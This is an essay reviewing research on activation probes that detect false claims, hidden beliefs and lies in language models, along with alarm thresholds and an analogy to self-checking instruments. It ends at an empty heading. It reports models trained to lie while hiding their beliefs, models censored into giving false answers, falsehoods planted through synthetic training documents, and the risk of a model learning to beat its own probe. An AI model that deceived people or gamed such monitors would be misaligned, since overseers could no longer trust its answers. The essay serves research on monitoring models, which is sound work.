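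Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for a bias towards one of the options, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so at least in that model, it was evidently detecting something other than the model's upcoming answer.

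The method still uses labels, but only to decide which end of the direction means "true". L doesn't determine this, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on each test set. With that rule, accuracy can't fall below 50%.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that coherence of this kind isn't specific to knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, by setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Its loss is exactly zero because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. They also proved that, for any probe and any arbitrary set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss under a slightly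 corrected version of L.

The proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained a probe meant to classify each review as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many runs, it separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

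A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This test is a little unfair, because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which makes her opinion relevant. For a model trained to follow instructions, the results were equally clear only when she repeated her opinion several times. But in another test, the prompt described her general position only once, and almost half the probes detected her opinion on texts about companies.

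According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method then finds the second most prominent, which may not be knowledge. Labels keep a probe from learning to detect random words such as "Banana" and "Shed", which don't match the labels, but it could still learn to detect common opinion, which matches them almost everywhere.

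### Wrong answers that a model can recognize

Better evidence comes from cases where truth and belief should differ. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it says Chicago when asked where she was born. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, along with right answers for comparison, and let the model continue writing. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the kind of question.

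Yang and Jia then applied a probe trained on unrelated trivia and science questions. It was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but considerably better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Uncertainty didn't explain this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average next-token entropy over the answer predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, and disagreement between repeated answers predicted it with an AUROC of 0.533.

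The direction also affected whether the models retracted their answers. When Yang and Jia pushed the activation at the last token of the answer towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Pushing it towards "true" almost eliminated retraction. The pushes also changed how often the model stopped writing after an answer. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama normally stopped right after 74% of its answers, but this fell to 0.2% with the push towards "false" and rose to 99% with the push towards "true". The effect on retraction is not explained entirely by whether the model kept writing, because the push towards "false" still raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 57% to 97% when the researchers added "is" after the answer to make it continue.

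This is the best evidence that a probe can read a state that a model uses and that differs from the truth. It also complicates the four-case table, because the same model represents the same claim as true while answering (a "momentary belief", in Yang and Jia's terms) and as false when the question changes. A belief detector that reads the model as it answers would miss the error about Clinton, even though a follow-up question would expose it. The pattern also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the probe predicted retraction less well there.

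### The effect of the surrounding text

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the text before a statement affects a probe's reading of it. One of their datasets contains claims about pictures the model can't see. A prompt might describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and then claim that the children are wet. For Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe gave such claims an average probability of 0.90 if the description implied them, 0.10 if it contradicted them, and 0.51 with no description. The model has no other information about the picture, so the probe must be reading whether the claim is true according to the text.

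A reasonable belief should change with relevant text, but these readings also changed with irrelevant text. On science questions, when the probe was trained without premises, an unrelated premise changed the reading about 0.9 times as much as a relevant one, and a premise of random characters changed it about as much as the relevant one. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is still large for text unrelated to the question.

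Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect" to test whether the models would follow the label or rely on what they had learned. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the label more. Moving a premise's activation along the direction changed the reading of the conclusion in the expected way, by up to about ten percentage points in Llama 2 13B, so the models seem to use this state when they draw inferences. But a claim that follows from an earlier false statement in the same text may score as true.

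### Characters with outdated beliefs

In role-play, a model can write things it would not otherwise represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

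A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, with little change in what the probe read. The researchers also trained the model in three ways. They fine-tuned it on 300 answers written in character, or put it through a longer procedure called character training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook. In the third, they trained it on bad medical advice, which tends to make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then had each version state a falsehood, challenged it, and separately tested whether it would reason from the falsehood:

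| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model still mostly represented the character's false claims as false and usually dropped them when challenged. A belief detector should work well here, although there is little need for one when the user asked for the role-play. Character training is harder to interpret, because it made the model defend falsehoods about as often as emergent misalignment did but changed the probe's score less than half as much. The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because its rise in score was measured on different falsehoods, mainly denials and endorsements of historical atrocities.

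The model did defend individual claims more often when they had higher probe scores. It defended claims one standard deviation below the average score about 7% of the time, and claims one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the relationship as real but not strong (the correlation was 0.21). They also acknowledge that the probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. The scores of the outdated claims give some reason to suspect this. They averaged 0.43 after the fine-tuning on answers in character, which implies almost 0.4 before it, while an ordinary falsehood scores about 0. The outdated claims therefore already scored as partly true before the fine-tuning, perhaps because people once wrote them as fact.

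### Censored answers and hidden beliefs

Some models give false answers because their developers trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often make false claims about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. If they represent their censored answers as false, a belief detector should flag those answers.

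The probe partly worked on censored answers about China, although its training data had nothing to do with China. Each pair of training examples contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probe classified censored answers about as well as the model itself did when asked to judge them as if another model had written them. On the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the probe did worse than asking the model. Asking came close to the performance of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects.

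Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's success as evidence that censored models represent whether their answers are true. They may be right, but the two statements in each training pair are identical, so the probe can't have learned to separate true statements from false ones. It learned to detect an instruction to be inaccurate, and it may be detecting a similar evasive mode in the censored answers. The researchers also chose the probe's layer and the wording of its training instructions partly by how well the probe did on ten of the censored questions, so the test didn't purely measure how well it transfers to censored answers.

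Asking worked well here because the models had the facts and were suppressing them. But the wording of the question mattered. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased, it reported a problem more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, got more discouraging results with 13 reasoning models specially trained to say the opposite of what they believe. He checked the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. Two kinds of probe and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse on these models than on ordinary models prompted to lie. In tests on 31 ordinary open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters, all three methods had worked better on more capable models. A detector that read the specially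 trained models' reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Probes trained on ordinary facts also mostly miss sycophantic lies, which supports his conclusion.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model is not necessarily lying when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested whether such disagreements indicate lying in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. In their example, a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer and answers "yes", while the probe favours "no".

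The study compared how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. A model "knows" better than its answer only if the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, and such cases were rare on two of the three datasets. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. The probes did better overall largely because their probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. On the third dataset, CREAK, confident disagreements were more common, but so were errors by the probe. The models' answers on CREAK were right only 50% to 51% of the time, so the prompt may have been a bad one.

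The models' answers also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. If the probe had captured everything the model represented about the answer, adding the model's output wouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the probe and the output draw on partly different pathways inside the model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has a single belief, which it either expresses or hides in its output.

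### Neither true nor false

A model that invents a birthday for an obscure person probably has no information about whether the date is right, so this case doesn't fit the four-case table, which assumes that a model represents every claim as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define three states. A claim counts as true if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, as false if what the model has learned supports its negation strongly enough, and as neither if there isn't enough support for either.

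To get examples of the third state, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested probes on 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the made-up statements confidently as true or false, even when the probes were able to abstain. They also produced confident classifications partway through a statement, on words like "city" and "of", before there was any claim to classify.

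Their alternative trains three probes, each separating one state from the other two, and converts their scores into probabilities. It also searches all of a statement's tokens for the signal, not just the last one. It classified the statements considerably better than the two-way probes and carried over better to the other subjects. Pushing activations along its "true" direction raised the probability of correct answers specifically, and the effect was much larger than with a difference-of-means direction.

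Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions aren't opposites, and they conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. The angle alone doesn't show this. Suppose true statements have an average activation of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and made-up ones (0, 3), so truth and falsehood are symmetrical. If each probe's direction runs from the average of the other two groups to its own group, the "true" direction is (1.5, −1.5) and the "false" direction is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles only because each probe also has to exclude the made-up statements.

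The evidence for a third state is stronger, but it comes from names like Staakess, which no model has seen. A probe could recognize these names by their unfamiliarity, much as some features in Gemma respond to unknown names. A harder test would use real people and places that the model has learned nothing about. If probes still find the third state there, it could be more useful than the other two for detecting confabulations. A detector could then flag a guess because the model has no information about it, even if the model doesn't represent the guess as false.

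### Likelihood, common opinion and the word "belief"

Some researchers argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans still came to track the truth about many things because it helped. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do, and Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that no state in a model meets their standards for belief.

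At least some probes do not simply measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, because they still work on negated statements about cities, where likely statements tend to be false. But plausibility does seem to affect probe scores. Probes do worse on plausible falsehoods than on absurd ones, and the outdated claims in the role-play study scored well above ordinary falsehoods.

The possibility that probes detect common opinion is much harder to rule out. A model learns most of its facts from what people assert, so a representation of "true" and a representation of "what most people would say is true" would agree on nearly every statement. Negation doesn't separate them, since most people also reject "Paris is not in France". Schouten and colleagues admit that they can't tell a model's beliefs from commonly held ones. A better test would use popular misconceptions that the model reliably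 avoids in its own answers and reasoning, with true and false versions written in the same style so that the probe can't rely on wording. A probe that detects common opinion would score the misconceptions as true, while one that detects the model's beliefs would score them as false.

On present evidence, "belief" is a reasonable shorthand for what some probes measure on short, familiar statements. Their readings there are accurate and fairly coherent, and changing the internal states they measure changes what the model does. The term is much less justified for a model's longer answers, or for subjects where the probe has to be retrained. The choice between these interpretations has limited importance for catching false claims. If a falsehood is common in the training text and the model has learned it as fact, a probe will miss it whether the probe measures likely text, common opinion or what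 the model represents as true.

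## Using the signal in practice: thresholds, false alarms and long answers

The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks claims, but users see only its alarms. How far they can trust an alarm also depends on where the developer sets the cut-off and how often the model is wrong. Long answers are more likely to set off at least one false alarm because they contain more claims.

### Why a good detector can give poor alarms

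Suppose a detector flags 80% of false claims (its recall) and 10% of true ones (its false-alarm rate). If its scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, which few probes reach on a model's own answers.

Now run it on 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false. It flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms are right (30%). If 30% of the claims are false, it flags 240 false claims and 70 true ones, and 240 of 310 alarms are right (77%). In general,

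share of alarms that are right = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of claims that are false, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. For the same detector and 1,000 claims:

| Claims that are false | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 67% | 536 | 33 | 94% |

The lower rows are realistic for some open-weight models. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found that 67% of the claims in biographies written by Llama 3.2 3B were false, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 70B. Better models make fewer errors, so a smaller share of the same detector's alarms will be right. To keep 77% of alarms right when only 5% of claims are false, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about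 1.2% with the same recall.

The detector is still informative when it raises no alarm. In the 5% case, it leaves 865 claims unflagged, and only 10 of them (1.2%) are false.

### Setting the cut-off

A developer can set the cut-off using labelled claims left out of the probe's training data. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, they score 1,000 true claims, sort the scores and put the cut-off just below the 100th highest. Recall is the share of false claims that score above that cut-off.

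A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. With the bell curves above, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% also cuts recall from 80% to 42%. When 5% of claims are false, the detector then gives 21 correct alarms and about 10 false ones per 1,000 claims. Most alarms are now correct, but the detector misses 29 of the 50 errors.

The AUROC equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so it gives weight to cut-offs that nobody would use. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids this. For example, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), next-token entropy and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, next-token entropy caught 30% of the errors and semantic entropy caught 39%.

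Another approach is to set the cut-off by comparing the harm from missed errors with the harm from false alarms. If a missed error does harm m and a false alarm does harm a, flagging a claim is worthwhile when its probability of being false exceeds a/(a + m). If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.1.

A probe's probabilities need to be calibrated for the setting where it is used, because they depend on the mix of true and false claims in its training data. Researchers often train on equal numbers of each. If such a probe gives a claim an 80% probability of being false, the odds are 4 to 1. Where only 5% of claims are false, the developer has to multiply those odds by 0.05/0.95, which gives odds of about 0.21 to 1, or a probability of about 17%.

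### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built a probe that scores every token as the model writes. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

To get labels, the researchers had models write long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then extracted the entities and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. They counted the last two groups as confabulations. A person who independently checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 80.6% of these errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

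The wrong flags matter because the same procedure labelled the test data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 extracted entities are false and the procedure catches them all. At a wrong-flag rate of 15.8%, it would also label about 126 of the 800 true entities as false, so 39% of the entities labelled false would be true. A probe could then score well partly by predicting which true facts are hard to confirm on the web.

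The basic version is a linear probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since the mistake may sit in one token, such as the final digits of "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters inside the model. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the AUROC first and the recall at a 10% false-alarm rate second:

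| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers, general | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long answers, medical | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes have a large lead on long answers, but part of it may come from how the researchers adapted semantic entropy. They cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much these differed in meaning. After "She was born in", one continuation might give a year and another a town, which would count as disagreement even if both were true. Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

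The probe's lead is less consistent elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy matched it on mathematics at 0.85. The trivia scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence had a higher AUROC than activation probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. The probes' advantage there was that they could give a warning before the model wrote anything.

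The adapters' drawback is that they change the model the probe monitors. When Obeso and colleagues trained them without constraints, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When they penalized changes to the model's token probabilities, the score was 71.2%, and the probe with adapters still had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

### Transfer to mathematics and to other models

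The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained only on entities, and other researchers found little transfer between general knowledge and mathematics. More varied training data may explain some of the improvement. Length could also contribute. A solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and models may write more when a problem is hard.

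Training the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on long answers lowered its AUROC on trivia answers by less than 0.05. Probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia examples did not narrow the gap. This is unfortunate because short answers are much cheaper to label.

Labels carry over from one model to another. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B as on text from Mistral itself. A developer can therefore reuse an existing labelled dataset, but still has to run their own model over the text to get its activations.

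Probes also worked on text other models wrote, typically with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. As with the observer models, the probes seem to detect mostly what any well-informed reader could detect.

### What the alarms cost

A 10% false-alarm rate is a problem in long answers. If an answer contains 20 true names and dates and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At a rate of 1%, the chance is still 18%.

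Obeso and colleagues also tried acting on the alarms. Using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they stopped the model and substituted an answer such as "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Their percentages for Llama 3.3 70B work out as follows for 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answer | 549 | 95 |
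| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. About 80% of its alarms were still right, because most of the model's answers were wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, just 7% of the alarms would have been right at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The researchers call the reliability of their probes "insufficient for production deployment", and these figures support that assessment.

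### Checking whole claims

A statement can be false even when every entity in it is real. For example, a model may write that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 when that person never belonged to it. Han and colleagues therefore score whole claims. GPT-4o-mini splits the finished answer into self-contained claims. The model that wrote the answer then processes each claim separately, and a probe scores the activation at the claim's last token. This activation comes from processing the rewritten claim rather than from writing the original answer.

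Probes trained on claims about general topics and tested on the biographies reached an AUROC of 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.76 for a 405-billion-parameter one, which is much larger than most models studied in this field. The probes beat semantic entropy and roughly matched the best methods that compare several sampled answers, while using up to 100 times less computation. Splitting the answer into claims still takes additional computation.

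The 0.76 isn't directly comparable with the 0.90 for entities, because the texts, the labels and the things being scored all differ.

Han and colleagues describe most of their probes as well calibrated because the more low-scoring claims they discard, the more accurate the remaining claims are. This shows that the probes rank claims well, but not that they are calibrated. For the smallest model, discarding claims by score did no better than discarding them at random until more than 70% were gone.

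### How many labels a probe needs

Labelling is the main expense. Han and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 claims by web search at about $6.60, two-thirds of it for the searches. Obeso and colleagues used 2,000 labelled long answers for each of three smaller models and reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 with adapters. Their main probes, trained on about 25,000 examples, had similar results. Too few labels can make a probe look useless, which probably explains the chance-level results on RAGTruth.

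Far fewer examples can be enough for some other properties. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples (examples of the thing to detect). Adding many negative examples, instead of training on equal numbers of each, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 and 3 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

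These results may not apply to confabulations. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, whereas many confabulations occur because the model doesn't know it. Negative examples are also harder to collect for facts than for spam, because someone has to verify that each claim is true.

Testing a detector can take more labeled claims than training it. With ten false claims in the test set, each miss lowers the measured recall by 10 percentage points. With 100 true claims, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises one false alarm on average and has a 37% chance of raising none. A developer who needs a low false-alarm rate therefore needs thousands of verified true claims for testing, preferably from the subjects that users ask about.

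### Quantized models

Many people run open-weight models in quantized form, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization slightly changes the activations, which could make a probe less accurate. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter and run on a single consumer graphics card. The probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92 to 0.96 on a set of Wikipedia claims, and almost 1 on HaluEval.

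The signal evidently survives quantization, but these scores probably overstate how well detection would work for a user. The models read supplied true and false answers instead of writing their own, and on HaluEval the wording alone can reveal which answers are false. All the models were quantized, so the experiment doesn't measure how much compression reduces accuracy. It also doesn't test whether a probe trained on the full-precision model still works after compression. A developer who quantizes a model should at least set the cut-off again, because a small shift in the scores could change the false-alarm rate considerably.

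### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already run probes in commercial models, but the documented uses are for detecting misuse, not factual errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. They tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long.

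Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar safeguard. A probe screens all traffic for content related to cyberattacks and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. For factual errors, Anthropic reports test results rather than readings of the model's activations. In the test, the model answers questions from memory.

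Before releasing a model, Anthropic examined its activations with a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In some conversations, the tool's output suggested that the model had made something up and internally represented it as fabricated. This is evidence that some confabulations leave an internal trace. But most of the conversations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how often such a trace appears or how many false alarms it would cause. There appears to be no public record of a company using an internal probe to check facts in a deployed chatbot.

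According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), scoring every token is practical only if the probe is part of the software that runs the model. Besides this engineering problem, the paper lists accuracy and finding the right place in the text as obstacles to wider use of probes.

The two-stage design would suit factual errors too. In the example with 5% false claims, the probe would send 135 of 1,000 claims to a web search. If the search confirmed all 40 real errors and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the 95 true claims, the rate in the test with planted errors, the user would see 55 alarms, of which 40 (73%) would be right. The searches would cost about a seventh as much as searching for every claim. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because obscure facts may mislead both the probe and the search.

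*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts on a probe's alarms. When a probe flags an entity in an answer from Gemma 3 12B, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes scored these choices during training. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, of which 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors by default. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it.

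Training a model against its own probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the training scores from a frozen copy of the original model.

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods on a closed commercial model, because its activations never leave the company's servers. They can only have an open-weight observer model read the closed model's answer. When Han and colleagues did this with text from GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.71 with a 405-billion-parameter one.

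## Where the comparison with a self-checking instrument holds and where it fails

Recall and false-alarm rates describe a detector's performance on claims that someone has already checked. To rely on an alarm about a new claim, a user needs a reason to expect the detector to work on that claim too. Engineers have several reasons to expect this of a self-validating sensor. They know how a fault changes the reading, they have tested the sensor on known signals, its internal checks depend little on the quantity it measures, and they know which problems it can't detect. Probes meet some of these conditions better than others.

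### Working out the size of an error

When the Oxford flow meter lost its thermometer, it could calculate how much the loss mattered. The standard rule for combining independent uncertainties gives

w² = (s × w_T)² + w₀²

where w is the uncertainty of the flow, w_T the uncertainty of the temperature, s the change in flow per degree, and w₀ the uncertainty from everything else. The meter's published figures fit s ≈ 0.00076 and w₀ ≈ 0.0079 kg/s. With a temperature uncertainty of 2 °C, w is √(0.0015² + 0.0079²) = 0.0080 kg/s. At 7 °C, it is √(0.0053² + 0.0079²) = 0.0095 kg/s. The sensitivity s follows from the flow formula, so nobody had to collect thousands of examples of failed thermometers to find it.

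Probes have no such formula. A developer fits their weights to labelled claims, and even a well-calibrated score doesn't indicate whether a date is off by one year or fifty. Probes also have no equivalent of s to show how the score should change with a new subject or a different phrasing.

Engineers don't always have a derivation either. Some faults are easy to detect but too rare or too expensive to study, and for these the Oxford design lets the sensor keep its reading and add a margin that its makers set by judgement. Such faults are exceptions for a sensor, whereas a probe's alarms always depend on how it performed on past examples. Research on how models recall facts may eventually help, but so far it only suggests which kinds of error leave a clearer trace, not how much clearer.

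### Telling results from artifacts

Physicists also use instruments whose errors they can't fully derive. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Allan Franklin co-wrote, lists seven strategies for telling a real result from an artifact, meaning an effect the apparatus itself produces. It adds two from the philosopher Ian Hacking, the last two in this table. The right-hand column applies them to probes.

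| Strategy | Example from physics | Counterpart for a probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce a known phenomenon (calibration) | A new spectrometer shows hydrogen's known spectral lines | The probe flags errors that researchers planted |
| Reproduce a known artifact | The spectrum of the oil around a sample shows up as expected | An irrelevant cue moves the score by a measured amount |
| Rule out other explanations | Lightning, dust and faulty transmission can't explain signals from Saturn's rings | Topic, difficulty and wording can't explain the score |
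| Argue from the results themselves | Galileo's spots of light near Jupiter moved as moons would | Scores stay coherent under negation and paraphrase |
| Explain the result with an established theory | The W particle's measured mass matched the prediction | A theory of recall predicts which errors the probe catches |
| Build the apparatus on an established theory | The electron microscope | None so far |
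| Use statistics | Physicists raised the bar for a new particle from three to four standard deviations because they were plotting so many graphs | Shuffled labels show how well the best of many layers does by chance |
| Intervene | Fluid injected into a cell changes its shape under the microscope | Pushing an activation towards "false" makes the model retract its answer |
| Confirm independently | Different kinds of microscope show the same dots in a cell | Different methods of reading the model agree |

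No strategy guarantees a correct result, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can. Researchers have applied most of these strategies to probes, with mixed results. The largest gap is the lack of a theory of what a probe should find, without which it is hard to name a result that would count against the probe. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing as reproducible but gives it only a "maybe" for falsifiability and for predictability.

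### Finding a signal to calibrate on

Calibration often needs a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for what the instrument is supposed to detect, and the choice of surrogate can be controversial. In an early search for gravitational waves, the physicist Joseph Weber reported a signal, but six other experiments found none. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and could detect them, but Weber's method of analysis could not. Franklin thinks this was a good reason to believe the critics.

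In a summary on a Cardiff University page, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the pulses need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have maintained his position longer by denying that a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the surrogate signal is uncontroversial in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to justify a doubtful one.

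Collins calls this problem the "experimenters' regress". A good detector gives correct results, but physicists may need a good detector to learn what the correct result is. A probe for false claims largely avoids this problem because people can check the claims. Collins accepts that there was no regress for one type of laser that was hard to build, since everyone agreed that a working one could vaporize concrete. A probe for belief-like states is closer to Weber's detector. Researchers have no independent record of what a model represents as true, so they must infer it from the model's behaviour.

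One possible surrogate is an artificial change to a model's activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares such changes with matched shams. When asked, none of eight models could tell the real changes from the shams, but a linear probe detected them well above chance in both models where the researchers had calibrated the strength of the change. A probe can therefore detect a known internal change that the model fails to report. Collins's objection applies here too, because an artificial change may have little in common with what happens when a model invents a birthday.

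A planted falsehood is a closer match. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as fact, for example that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They repeated this with other falsehoods, then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. The probes mostly labelled the planted claim true and the real fact false, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

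The probes failed this calibration as detectors of false claims. They did better as detectors of belief-like states, because the models also used most of the falsehoods in their reasoning and defended them in debate. But the probes gave similar readings when the researchers only stated the falsehood in a persuasive prompt, and models prompted this way often abandoned it when challenged. The probes evidently don't distinguish well between a claim a model is going along with and one it will defend.

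### Planting an artifact

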